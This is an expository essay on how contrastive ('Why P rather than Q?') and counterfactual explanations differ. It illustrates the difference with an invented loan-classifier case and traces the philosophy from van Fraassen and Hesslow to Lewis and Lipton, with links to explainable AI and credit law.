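# Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations: How "Why P rather than Q?" Differs from "What Would Have Changed the Outcome?"

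## The two kinds of explanation, shown on one loan refusal

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" by citing what made the difference between P, which happened, and Q, a stated alternative that did not. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Philosophers began writing about contrastive why-questions in the 1970s, and psychologists took up both kinds of reasoning in the following decades. Both are now used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of computer programs understandable to people. Many authors in that field use the two terms interchangeably, but others object.

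In this invented example, a lender runs every loan application through a program that uses the applicant's number of past missed payments, savings and annual income. The program refuses anyone who has both three or more missed payments and less than £10,000 in savings. Of the rest, it approves those who earn £40,000 or more and refers the others to a loan officer for a decision.

Such a program is a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of several classes, here refusal, referral and approval. An input's features are the pieces of information that describe it. Miller (2018) uses a similar toy example in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the designers of such systems. Miller's classifier sorts images of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. Real classifiers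 can be far less transparent. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of a modern classifier can consist of millions of interdependent variables. The lender's rule fits in two sentences, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

Nora earns £30,000, has £2,000 in savings and has missed three payments. The program refuses her. Ben has the same income and savings but has missed only one payment, and the program refers him.

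### Why refused rather than referred?

Suppose Nora asks, "Why was I refused rather than referred?" Her refusal is the fact, the actual outcome that she wants explained. Referral is the foil, the alternative that did not occur and that she contrasts with the fact. Miller takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In Lipton's own account, the answer to such a question cites a difference in causes.

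The question is easy to answer by comparing Nora with Ben, who got the loan she was refused and differs from her in one feature. She had missed three payments, and he had missed one.

A full account of Nora's refusal would have to mention her savings, because the program refuses only people who meet both conditions, and with £10,000 in the bank she would not have been refused. But her savings do not explain why she was refused and Ben was not. Ben has exactly as little, and a feature that the two share cannot account for their different treatment. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, makes the same point with birds. A program labels a picture as a crow, and someone asks why it did not choose magpie. Mentioning the beak, feathers and feet does not help, because magpies have those too. A useful answer cites the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

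*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) also uses credit decisions as an illustration, comparing two people with similar backgrounds but different credit risk levels. Its explanations have one part that differs between the two cases and one that both share. For Nora and Ben, the missed payments would go in the differing part. Savings under £10,000 and income under £40,000 would go in the shared part, because the low savings are needed for three missed payments to lead to a refusal, and the modest income is needed for one missed payment to lead to a referral rather than an approval.

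Strictly, though, Nora asked about two outcomes for herself and did not mention Ben. Nobody can observe a case in which the program refers this same Nora, so Ben's case stands in for it. Miller, following the philosopher Ylikoski, calls such a stand-in a surrogate. He distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where the foil is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where both events took place in different situations. The choice of surrogate affects the answer. "Because of your missed payments" is the right answer when Nora is compared with Ben. If she had compared herself with a referred applicant who had also missed three payments but had £12,000 saved, the explanation would have been the difference in savings.

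### What would have got her referred?

Nora might instead ask what would have got her referred. The answer is a counterfactual conditional, which says that if A had been the case, B would have been the case, where A is not in fact the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that philosophers also use the term for conditionals whose if-clause may turn out to be true. For example, someone who says that Jones would show exactly his present symptoms if he had taken arsenic may be arguing that he did take it. In Nora's case, the if-clause is known to be false, because her savings are on file and they are not £10,000.

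Wachter and her co-authors described the form of explanation that most concerns lenders. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Under their general definition, the explanation names the values of certain variables that led to the result and gives other values that would have led to a different result if "all other variables had remained constant".

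That last condition matters because counterfactual conditionals always depend on background facts. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only given oxygen and a dry match head. Philosophers since Nelson Goodman in 1947 have struggled to say which background facts one may assume. The problem is simpler for a classifier, at least on paper, because one can change one feature, leave the others alone and run the program again. The table shows this for Nora, with Ben for comparison.

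| Applicant | Missed payments | Savings | Income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 3 | £2,000 | £30,000 | Refusal |
| Ben | 1 | £2,000 | £30,000 | Referral |
| Nora with one missed payment fewer | 2 | £2,000 | £30,000 | Referral |
| Nora with more savings | 3 | £10,000 | £30,000 | Referral |
| Nora with more income | 3 | £2,000 | £40,000 | Refusal |
| Nora with one missed payment fewer and more income | 2 | £2,000 | £40,000 | Approval |
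| Nora with more savings and more income | 3 | £10,000 | £40,000 | Approval |

Nora would have been referred if she had missed one fewer payment or had savings of £10,000. Either change alone would have been enough, but a higher income alone would not.

The two kinds of explanation overlap here. If Nora's three missed payments are the only difference between her and Ben, then the program would have referred her if she had had his record. The comparison with Ben therefore yields a counterfactual conditional, but it could not have yielded the one about savings, which is just as true.

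*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the usual definition of a counterfactual as the closest alternative input that leads to a different outcome. By this definition, the better of the two changes is the closer one, but the rule gives no way to compare one missed payment with £8,000. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe how a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Wachter and her co-authors accept that one decision may have several counterfactuals and think that a varied set will often help people more than the single closest one.

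### When approval is the foil

If Nora asks instead why the program refused her rather than approving her, Ben is no longer a suitable comparison, because he was not approved either. An applicant with Ben's record and savings but an income of £45,000 was approved. Nora differs from that applicant in two features, missed payments and income, and both belong in the answer.

The counterfactual answer also includes income. No single change to Nora's application would have led to approval. She would have needed an income of £40,000 together with either fewer missed payments or £10,000 in savings, as the last two rows of the table show.

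Her income played no part in the refusal, because the program refuses people without regard to what they earn. It matters to the new question because it would have kept her from being approved even if she had not been refused. Changing the foil made her income relevant, although the fact and the program stayed the same.

The foil matters for counterfactual explanations too, although people often ask "What would have changed the outcome?" without naming one. With three possible outcomes, that question is incomplete. Taken literally, it can be answered with a change that leads only to referral, so an applicant who wanted the money may come away believing that £10,000 in savings would have secured it. Barocas and his co-authors criticise the literature on this ground. They imagine a careful borrower who will accept a loan only at a low interest rate. A lender tells her that more income would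 have qualified her for a loan, without saying that this loan carries a high rate. She has learned nothing about how to get the loan she wants, and she may not know that a cheaper one exists.

### Where the two can separate

The two kinds of explanation can differ in what the person asks, what the answer compares, and what the answer is for. None of these differences separates the two kinds perfectly.

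People ask both questions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask AI systems, which researchers compiled from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. The bank has separate entries for "Why Not" (why a prediction differs from the one the user expected) and "How to Be That" (how to change the input to get the other prediction). A footnote describes the difference as subtle and dependent on context. Users may ask "Why Not" when a prediction surprises them and they want a comparison, and "How to Be That" when they want to know how to get a better result. Yet the same work recommends some of the same techniques for both questions. It also uses the label "contrastive explanation" for a statement of how a defendant would need to change for a program to predict a low risk of reoffending, which is a counterfactual explanation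 in the sense used for Nora.

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, or two cases such as Nora and Ben, while a counterfactual explanation compares one case with an altered copy of itself. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, and add that it blurs when a classifier has only two classes. They are right about the foil, because if the lender could only refuse or accept people, nobody would need to ask "rather than what?" But part of the difference remains even with two classes. Suppose the lender accepted everyone it now refers or approves. It would still accept Ben and refuse Nora, the missed payments would still be the only difference between them, and having £10,000 in savings would still have got Nora accepted.

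The two explanations serve different purposes, and this is the difference that affects people most. If Nora wants to know what to do before she applies again, it is more useful to tell her about the savings, which the comparison with Ben leaves out. If she wants to know what the lender held against her but not against Ben, the answer is her missed payments, even though she can't change them.

American credit law requires lenders to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. The official guidance suggests that lenders find these by checking on which factors the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Both methods compare the applicant with other people, as Nora compares herself with Ben, but it is unclear whether lenders use them. Barocas and his co-authors observe that such reasons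 serve as a justification of the decision, while counterfactual explanations give guidance for getting a different one. They also warn that guidance focused on whatever is easiest to change could conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race.

Guidance can also be unrealistic. The program can raise Nora's savings while holding her income fixed, but she may have to take a second job to save £8,000, which would raise her income too.

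Counterfactual explanations, like contrastive ones, can also help a person understand a decision. Wachter and her co-authors give them three aims: to help a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change next time. European law has since moved in the same direction. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. This is counterfactual information, and the Court said it required an explanation so that the customer could understand and challenge the decision.

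The two notions can also be combined. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which deals with automated homes, defines a counterfactual explanation as one containing the minimal change that would have produced a specific foil instead of the fact. On that definition, Nora's question about referral has a foil and can be answered in terms of changes, which may leave little for a separate notion of contrastive explanation to do. The savings complicate this, because they belong in the answer to "What would have got her referred?" but do not distinguish Nora from Ben. It remains open whether a contrastive explanation is a counterfactual explanation with the foil named and a particular comparison chosen, or whether "Why P rather than Q?" calls for something that no list of changes can supply.

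## Contrast classes and the first theories of "Why P rather than Q?", 1974 to 1988

Any event has many causes, but people who explain it mention only a few. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) retells a famous example that Hart and Honoré gave in 1959. People explain a fire by citing a dropped lighted cigarette but do not mention the oxygen in the air, although the fire may have needed it just as much. From the 1970s onwards, several philosophers traced this selectiveness to the question an explanation answers. Someone who asks why an event happened often has an alternative in mind, and that alternative helps determine which causes are worth mentioning.

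### Willie Sutton and the unspoken alternative

Alan Garfinkel made the case with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly replied "That's where the money is" when someone asked him why he robbed banks. The questioner is a journalist in Miller's version and a priest in the version in Gijsbers's *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2017). The misunderstanding is easier to see with a priest. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than some other kind of place. His reply doesn't answer the priest's question, because honest people also know where the money is.

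The two men had the same fact in mind but different foils. Garfinkel concluded that people explain a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it", as Miller quotes him, rather than a state of affairs alone.

One story cannot prove that every why-question works this way, and Gijsbers describes two ways to resist the conclusion. Perhaps Sutton did explain why he robbed banks and the priest wanted to know more, or perhaps Sutton gave one part of the full explanation and the priest was interested in another. It is also possible that "Why do you rob banks?" has a single clear meaning, and that Sutton misjudged which of several correct answers would be useful to a priest. On any of these readings, Sutton cited something true and relevant to his robberies but missed what the priest was asking. Naming the foil is enough to clear up the misunderstanding.

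### Van Fraassen's contrast class

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a general theory on the same idea, which he credited to Bengt Hansson, who had circulated an unpublished manuscript in 1974. The standard example is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It can mean why he ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate it rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than somebody else ate it. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question but not the second, since another fruit would have fed him too.

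In van Fraassen's theory an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and three things determine which question a person is asking:

- The topic, Pₖ, is the proposition that the person wants explained. It corresponds to the fact in "Why P rather than Q?"
- The contrast class, X = {P₁, …, Pₖ, …}, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
- The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of reason the person is asking for.

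He writes the question as the triple Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩. When Nora, the loan applicant, asks why the program refused her rather than referring her, the topic Pₖ is her refusal and the contrast class X contains refusal and referral. If she asks why it refused her rather than approving her, the topic stays the same, but the contrast class now contains refusal and approval.

The relevance relation is needed because two people can agree on the topic and the alternatives and still want different kinds of answer. Someone who asks why blood circulates through the body may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. Van Fraassen tells a story about a nobleman's tower whose shadow spoils tea on the terrace. The nobleman explains the shadow's length by a physical cause, the height of the tower. When a housemaid is asked about the tower, she explains its height by the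 nobleman's motive, because she believes he wanted the shadow to fall on that terrace every evening.

On this theory, anyone who asks a why-question presupposes that the topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class is false, and that at least one true proposition bears the relation R to the topic and the contrast class, so that there is something to cite as a reason. The second presupposition is why it makes no sense, as van Fraassen observes, to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis (a disease that can follow untreated syphilis) if both men have it.

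People do not always know whether these presuppositions hold. Van Fraassen therefore says that a question arises in a context if what people there accept implies the first two presuppositions and does not contradict the third. They need not know the answer, but they must not believe there is none. Because audiences accept different things, the same question can arise for one and not for another.

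A direct answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A". A person who gives it claims that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false and that A is true. For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A is relevant, meaning that A bears R to the topic and the contrast class. Many philosophers would expect "because" to bring in a counterfactual conditional as well, perhaps that Pₖ would not have been true without A, but he rejects this. A. J. Ayer reviewed *The Scientific Image*, the book that presents this theory, in the London Review of Books, and considered the lack of counterfactual elements a great merit of the account.

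But relevance does not make an answer good. Van Fraassen judges answers by how probable they are, how far they favour the topic over its alternatives, and how they compare with other possible answers. An answer does best on the second test if, together with accepted background theory, it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. Otherwise it should shift probability in the topic's favour, which it can do even while making the topic itself less probable. In his example there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and ten of them, including the topic, start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 but leaves every other outcome far less probable than that, so it still favours the topic.

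The people judging an answer already know that the topic is true, and if they used that knowledge, the topic's probability would be 1 whatever the answer was. They therefore have to set aside some of what they know, but van Fraassen admits that neither he nor the earlier writers he discusses can say much about how to choose what to set aside. Goodman's problem about which background facts to keep when judging a counterfactual conditional is much the same, so van Fraassen still faces the difficulty even though he avoids the conditional.

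He also puts few limits on R. He is willing to admit even witches' spells as relevant and to reject them only in the later evaluation. A questioner can choose a relation that is itself counterfactual, for example by asking for something without which the topic would not have been true. On this theory, a contrastive answer can therefore contain a counterfactual but does not need one.

### Hesslow's two conditions and the barn fire

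In the 1980s, Germund Hesslow gave the alternatives a larger role, holding that the comparison determines which causes are relevant. In his account, an explanation addresses a difference between objects, one of which has a certain property that the others lack.

Miller sets out the definition. Let *a* be the object in question, *E* the property to explain, and *R* the reference class, which is the set of objects that *a* is compared with (*R* no longer stands for van Fraassen's relevance relation). *Ca* means that the cause *C* was present in the case of *a*, and ¬ means "not". The arrow □→ is the usual sign for a counterfactual conditional, with the if-clause on its left. Then *Ca* is an adequate explanation of why *a* has *E*, relative to *R*, if and only if:

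1. for every *x* in *R*, *Cx* □→ *Ex*
2. ¬*Ca* □→ ¬*Ea*

The first condition is that any comparison object would have had the property if the cause had been present in its case too. The second is that the object in question would not have had the property without the cause.

Hesslow's example is a barn that catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The reference class is other barns, which did not burn. The cigarette meets the first condition because those barns would have burned if someone had dropped a lit cigarette in them. It meets the second because this barn would not have caught fire without it.

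Oxygen meets only the second condition. Without it there would have been no fire, but the other barns also had oxygen and did not burn, so it is false that they would have burned if they had contained oxygen. Dry hay and the lack of sprinklers fail for the same reason, since most barns have dry hay and no sprinklers. All of these are causes of the fire, but only the cigarette explains why this barn burned and the others did not.

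A different reference class gives a different explanation. Suppose the other barns are damp and farmhands regularly drop cigarettes in them without starting a fire. The cigarette now fails the first condition, but the dry hay meets it, because any of those barns would have burned if its hay had been dry.

This also shows a weakness in the definition. The first condition applies to every member of the reference class, so one damp barn among a hundred dry ones disqualifies the cigarette. To get the natural answer, we have to restrict the class to normal barns, and the two conditions provide no rule for deciding which barns are normal.

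In the loan refusal, with Ben as the whole reference class, the definition selects Nora's missed payments. Ben would have been refused if he had missed three payments, and Nora would not have been refused if she had missed fewer. Her low savings meet the second condition but fail the first, because Ben's are just as low and the program did not refuse him.

Hesslow's work already connected contrastive and counterfactual explanation, because both of his conditions are counterfactual conditionals. The second condition alone gives a counterfactual explanation, in which the outcome changes if the cause is removed. The first adds the contrast by specifying what the same cause would have done elsewhere. On this definition, every adequate contrastive explanation therefore includes a counterfactual explanation, but not every counterfactual explanation is an adequate contrastive one, as the example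 of Nora's savings shows.

Others came to similar views. In 1974 J. L. Mackie had described a cause as what makes the difference given a set of background conditions, which he called a causal field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* classes his account as counterfactual. Rebecca Schweder later argued that the beliefs and presuppositions of the people involved fix a reference class, and that the answer to a why-question contains an implicit counterfactual claim.

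### Lewis and the invitation from Monash

David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is too large for anyone to recite in full. A car crash may depend on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has causes of its own, and the crash's causal history also includes the birth of the driver's grandmother. People who ask why-questions always settle for part of the history, and they have ways of indicating which part they want.

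Adding "rather than Q" is one of those ways. It limits the request to information about the part of P's causal history that would not also have belonged to Q's if Q had happened instead. An answer can therefore cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q.

Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala or Wellington. He answers that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. The invitation was part of the causal history of his going to Melbourne. If he had gone to Oxford instead, an invitation from Monash would presumably not have been among the causes of that trip.

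He adds that it would have been wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather, nice scenery and plenty of trains. His liking for such places was one of the causes of his visit. But it would equally have been a cause of his visiting any of the other three, so it does not help to explain why he chose Melbourne over them.

Speakers can indicate a foil by stress alone. If someone asked Lewis why he *flew* to Brisbane, he would say that he had too little time to take the train. He would leave out his reasons for wanting to be there, because he would have had them however he travelled.

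Unlike van Fraassen, Lewis did not think that every why-question has a contrast class. He distinguished contrastive questions from plain ones and used the distinction to solve a puzzle about chance. Scientists seem able to explain chance events, yet it seems to be the nature of chance that nothing explains why one outcome occurred rather than another. A radon-222 atom, for example, has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. Suppose that one does. Its decay has a causal history, which we can cite to answer the plain question of why it decayed. But if the atom had survived, the history leading up to its survival would have been exactly the same, so the question of why it decayed rather than surviving has no positive answer.

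Lewis held that this is so whatever the probabilities of the two outcomes. Van Fraassen's standard is more lenient, because he credits an answer for shifting probability towards the topic, even if it leaves the alternatives possible.

On Lewis's account, a contrastive answer needs a counterfactual. To know whether the invitation explains the choice of Melbourne, we have to consider what would have caused a trip to Oxford that never took place. Lewis also believed that causation itself rests on counterfactuals of the form "if the first event had not happened, the second would not have happened", but he did not want his account of explanation to depend on that. Even if another theory of causation is correct, a contrastive answer still requires the comparison with a hypothetical history.

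Lewis's account also differs from Hesslow's in what it compares. Hesslow compares Nora with other applicants, while Lewis compares what happened to her with something else that might have happened to her. Her low savings pass Lewis's test because they were a cause of her refusal but would not have been a cause of her referral. If she had missed only two payments, the program would have referred her even with higher savings. Her three missed payments pass for a similar reason: if £10,000 in savings had got her referred, the missed payments would not have helped to bring the referral about. Lewis's test therefore admits both of the factors that a counterfactual explanation could have given her as things to change, whereas the comparison with Ben picked out only one. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton later argued that the test is too easy to pass.

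### Temple's objection

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that contrastive questions are ordinary why-questions. A person who asks "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P is true and Q is false. Temple concluded that the person is asking why this is so, not why P and Q exclude each other. Nora, for instance, does not need to hear why one application cannot be both refused and referred. Since "P and not-Q" is an ordinary proposition, the contrastive question has the form "Why X?", with "P and not-Q" as X.

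Explaining "P and not-Q" means explaining each half. To explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, we explain why he ate it and why he did not throw it away. Gijsbers reports that John Carroll took the same position in 1997. Carroll later allowed that "P rather than Q" and "P and not-Q" differ slightly in meaning, but he still seems to have thought that explaining "P and not-Q" is enough to explain "P rather than Q".

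The proposal is attractively simple because it needs no separate theory of contrastive explanation. It can also account for some effects of changing the foil. When Nora asks why she was refused rather than approved, the second half of her question is why she was not approved, and her income is relevant to that half.

The difficulty is with the first half, the plain question of why the program refused Nora, which is the same whatever the foil. A full answer to that question has to include her savings, whereas the missed payments alone were enough in the comparison with Ben. Temple could reply that the shorter answer was always incomplete and seemed sufficient only because Nora already took her savings for granted. Lipton thought the reduction requires a fuller answer than the questioner wants.

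If Temple is right, the words "rather than Q" do not introduce a counterfactual, and a contrastive answer needs only what two plain explanations need. Those explanations may still involve counterfactuals. On Lewis's view of causation, every causal explanation depends on one, even an explanation that mentions no foil, such as a plain account of why the program refused Nora.

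## Lipton's Difference Condition and the counterfactual question behind it, 1990 to 2017

Peter Lipton accepted neither Temple's reduction nor Lewis's test, and in 1990 he proposed the Difference Condition. Under this condition, we explain why P rather than Q by naming a cause of P that has no counterpart, or "corresponding event", in the history of not-Q. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, count Lipton's theory among the best known and most explicit accounts of contrastive explanation.

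Lipton's usual example is the question of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. Here P is Smith's contracting paresis and Q is Jones's contracting it. Suppose that Smith had syphilis and Jones never did.

First, the answer must name a cause of P, and Smith's syphilis is one. His red hair isn't, even if it is the most obvious difference between the two men, because it did nothing to make him ill.

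"Not-Q" means that Jones stayed free of paresis, and the history of not-Q is his actual medical record. The term is easy to misread as Jones's paresis, which never happened and so has no history to search.

The corresponding event is one that would bear the same relation to Q as the cited cause bears to P. If the cited cause is Smith's syphilis, the corresponding event would be Jones having syphilis. Jones did not have it, so Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's infection would still have been a cause of his paresis, but it would not have explained the contrast.

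If we ask why the program refused Nora rather than Ben, the condition selects her missed payments, as Hesslow's definition did.

### Foils that could have happened too

Smith and Jones could both have developed paresis, so Jones's paresis is a compatible foil, one that could have been true together with the fact. Lipton pointed out that compatible foils are common, although the words "rather than" suggest that the foil excludes the fact. A famine in India one year is compatible with a famine there in another year, or with one in another country in the same year. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the Philosophy Prize won't withdraw the question on learning that the committee sometimes awards two. Many other foils do exclude the fact. The mercury in a thermometer, for instance, can't rise and fall at the same moment.

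Lipton used such foils against two rival views. The first, the exclusion model, says that we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then showing that it ruled out the foil. The second step is impossible here, because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill too. Yet Smith's syphilis still explains why Smith rather than Jones became ill.

The exclusion model also fails when fact and foil do exclude each other. If the model were right, whatever explained the fact against one such foil would explain it against all of them. Suppose Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude, and Johnson and Williams run unusually well in thin air while Christie does not. The altitude may then explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but it does not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won.

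Lewis avoids that mistake because he requires something that was a cause of the fact but would not have been a cause of the foil, and the altitude would have helped Williams to win. With compatible foils, however, his test is too easy to pass. Suppose that both men had syphilis. Smith's syphilis passes because it was a cause of his paresis and would not have been a cause of Jones's, which would have come from Jones's own infection. But it can't explain why only Smith developed paresis. Similarly, India's lack of food reserves would pass the test as an explanation of why there was a famine in India rather than Egypt, even if Egypt had no reserves either.

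Lipton then used Lewis's own example to argue against him. Suppose that Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis in 1979 and he could accept only one invitation. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash, and it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. It therefore still passes Lewis's test, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash, because Oxford had invited him too.

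One possible repair is to require the answer to cite a kind of cause, rather than a particular cause, that would have played no part in bringing about the foil. This rules out citing Monash's invitation when both universities invited Lewis, since an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. But if Lewis only goes where he is invited, the same is true when only Monash invited him, so the repaired test also rejects Lewis's original answer, which was a good one.

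The paresis case also counts against Temple's view that explaining a contrast means explaining both of its halves. Only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and in the example nobody knows why they do and others don't, so we can't fully explain why Smith developed it. We can still explain why Smith rather than Jones did, because only Smith had syphilis. If Lipton is right, a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone.

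### Mill's method and the gaps that Lipton admitted

The Difference Condition resembles the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's version of the controlled experiment. An investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with one where it does not. If the two share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, the investigator may infer that it is a cause. Doctors who did not know what causes paresis could learn it by comparing Smith with Jones, if syphilis was the only relevant difference in their medical histories. Someone explaining the contrast already knows the causes, but also looks for an earlier difference between the two cases.

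Lipton departs most clearly from Lewis in comparing two actual histories, whereas Lewis compares what happened with a history that would have led to the foil. On Lipton's account, the invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford if and only if Oxford did not also invite him. We can find out whether it did by reading his letters, without imagining a trip to Oxford.

Lipton admitted that the account was too simple. He had no principled way of saying which absence is the corresponding one. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton also left open how broadly one may describe a cause when looking for its counterpart, and whether the missing counterpart must be something that would have caused the foil. Real cases seldom differ in only one cause. Several differences may reinforce or counteract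 one another, and Lipton did not say what an explanation must then include.

Some contrasts involve only one actual case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is only one thermometer, and no second case in which the temperature didn't rise. When a particle passes through a field and leaves its straight path, the field makes the difference, but the straight path is only what the particle would have followed without the field. In both examples we easily recognise the cause that made the difference, but the idea of a corresponding event doesn't help us find it.

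Nora's original question, why the program refused her rather than referring her, has the same difficulty because it concerns one application with one history. The condition gives a clear answer only after Ben's application supplies a second history, and the foil then changes from Nora's referral to Ben's refusal.

### From Jones back to Smith

Lipton then asked why "rather than" makes fact and foil sound incompatible even when they are not. He began with Mill's method. The investigator compares Smith with Jones, but would ideally compare Smith with himself in a situation as close as possible to the actual one, except that Smith does not have paresis. Nobody can observe that situation, so Jones serves as a surrogate for it, as Ben did in Nora's case.

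According to Lipton, someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis is often interested only in Smith. The person wants to know why Smith has the disease, as opposed to whatever would have been the case if he did not have it. The question about Jones therefore seems to contrast incompatible outcomes, because Smith cannot both have paresis and lack it.

The questioner therefore wants to know what would have been different if Smith had not contracted paresis. Since the questioner is looking for a cause, and causes come before their effects, the question is about what would have been different *earlier*. The answer is a backward counterfactual, a conditional about how earlier things would have differed if a later thing had been different.

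Most counterfactual conditionals people use run forwards, from cause to effect. In most situations, it is plainly true that if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. It is much harder to say what would have been different beforehand if the match had not lit. Perhaps nobody would have struck it, or it would have been damp when struck. Lipton took this point from Lewis, who observed that backward counterfactuals are far vaguer than forward ones.

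Lewis resolved the vagueness in what he called the standard way, by holding strictly that the past would have been the same even if the present had been different. Lipton thought this an overreaction and raised two objections. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature together fix the present, so a different present with the same past would require different laws. It would follow that if a certain reader had not seen Lipton's article, the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis accepted this kind of consequence, but Lipton found it incredible.

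The other objection is that Lewis's account of contrastive explanation works only if the past is allowed to differ. Lewis said that his liking for places with good friends does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, because it would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. But if that liking had taken him to Oxford, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If instead everything had stayed the same until the last minute and he had somehow found himself in Oxford, there would be no reason to say that his liking for places with good friends, but not the Monash invitation, would have been a cause of the trip.

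This second objection is more damaging because it relies on Lewis's own theory. Lewis could reply that he was describing only the standard way of resolving the vagueness, and that explanation requires a different one. This reply would bring him close to Lipton, who thought that in explanatory contexts people hold the laws constant and let the past vary.

### Focusing and fixing

If the past may vary, the vagueness returns. Lipton suggested that people name foils partly to reduce it, and that a foil can do so in two ways.

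A foil can make the supposition more specific. Johnson could have lost the race in so many ways that nobody can say what would have been different if he had. If we suppose that he lost to Christie, we have a better idea of what would have been different. Similarly, it is hard to say what would have been different if Lewis had not gone to Monash, but easier if we suppose that he went to Oxford.

A foil can also determine which part of the past is held fixed. If there had been no famine in India, perhaps there would have been no drought, or perhaps the government would have built up food reserves. Someone who asks why the famine came this year and not in other years keeps the lack of reserves fixed, because India had none in those years either, so the answer is the drought. Someone who asks why there was a famine in India and not in other countries that had a drought keeps the drought fixed,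 so the answer is the lack of reserves.

In Smith's case, the question becomes how his past would have differed if he had not contracted paresis, holding fixed everything it had in common with Jones's. Naming Jones specifies what to hold fixed, so the questioner doesn't have to list the similarities or even know what they are.

Nora can use a foil in the same way. Suppose she asks what would have been different about her application if the program had not refused her. She might have missed fewer payments or had more savings, and her question doesn't specify which. If she says she means referral rather than approval, she narrows the question but leaves both possibilities open. When she names Ben, whose savings and income are the same as hers, she holds those fixed, so only the missed payments can differ.

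Anyone can check the forward conditionals about Nora's savings and missed payments by running the program, so they aren't vague. The indeterminacy arises only when we reason back from the outcome, because more than one change leads to the same result.

A contrastive question can therefore be a way of asking a counterfactual question precisely enough to get an answer. The two kinds of explanation still differ, because the comparison with Ben excludes the counterfactual about Nora's savings, even though that counterfactual is true.

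A counterfactual explanation supposes a change in the circumstances and states the outcome that would follow. Someone who asks why something happened already knows the outcome, so they can only suppose a different outcome and work backwards to the cause. Once we have found the missed payments this way, we can state the result forwards and say that Nora would have been referred if she had had Ben's record.

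Lipton did not always distinguish the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual". When he compares his account with the older deductive-nomological model, he calls an answer that identifies what made the difference "a counterfactual explanation", although it is contrastive by the definitions used here. On the deductive-nomological model, we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular conditions. Such a deduction shows that the event had to happen, but nobody can produce one for most everyday events. A contrastive answer comes close to showing the same thing and is much easier to give, because the foil lets us take for granted everything the two cases share.

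Sometimes the contrastive answer is better even when a full deduction is available. Lipton imagines that his car is belching thick black smoke and that God gives him a complete deductive explanation of it. Many of the causes in that explanation also make the car run normally, so removing one may only stop the engine from working. It would help him more to learn why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

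Lipton thought that adding a counterfactual element to the Difference Condition might help with the thermometer and the deflected particle, but he did not develop the idea. The idea does give the right result for the double invitation. When we consider how things would have differed if Lewis had gone to Oxford, we keep the Monash invitation fixed because Oxford invited him too, so the Monash invitation does not explain his choice.

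### Which facts and foils belong together

A foil can hold the causal history fixed only if it shares enough of that history with the fact. Not every pair does. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?", which makes no sense as a question. Lipton required P and not-Q to have largely similar causal histories. Sober proposed that they should trace back to a common cause that makes the fact more probable than the foil.

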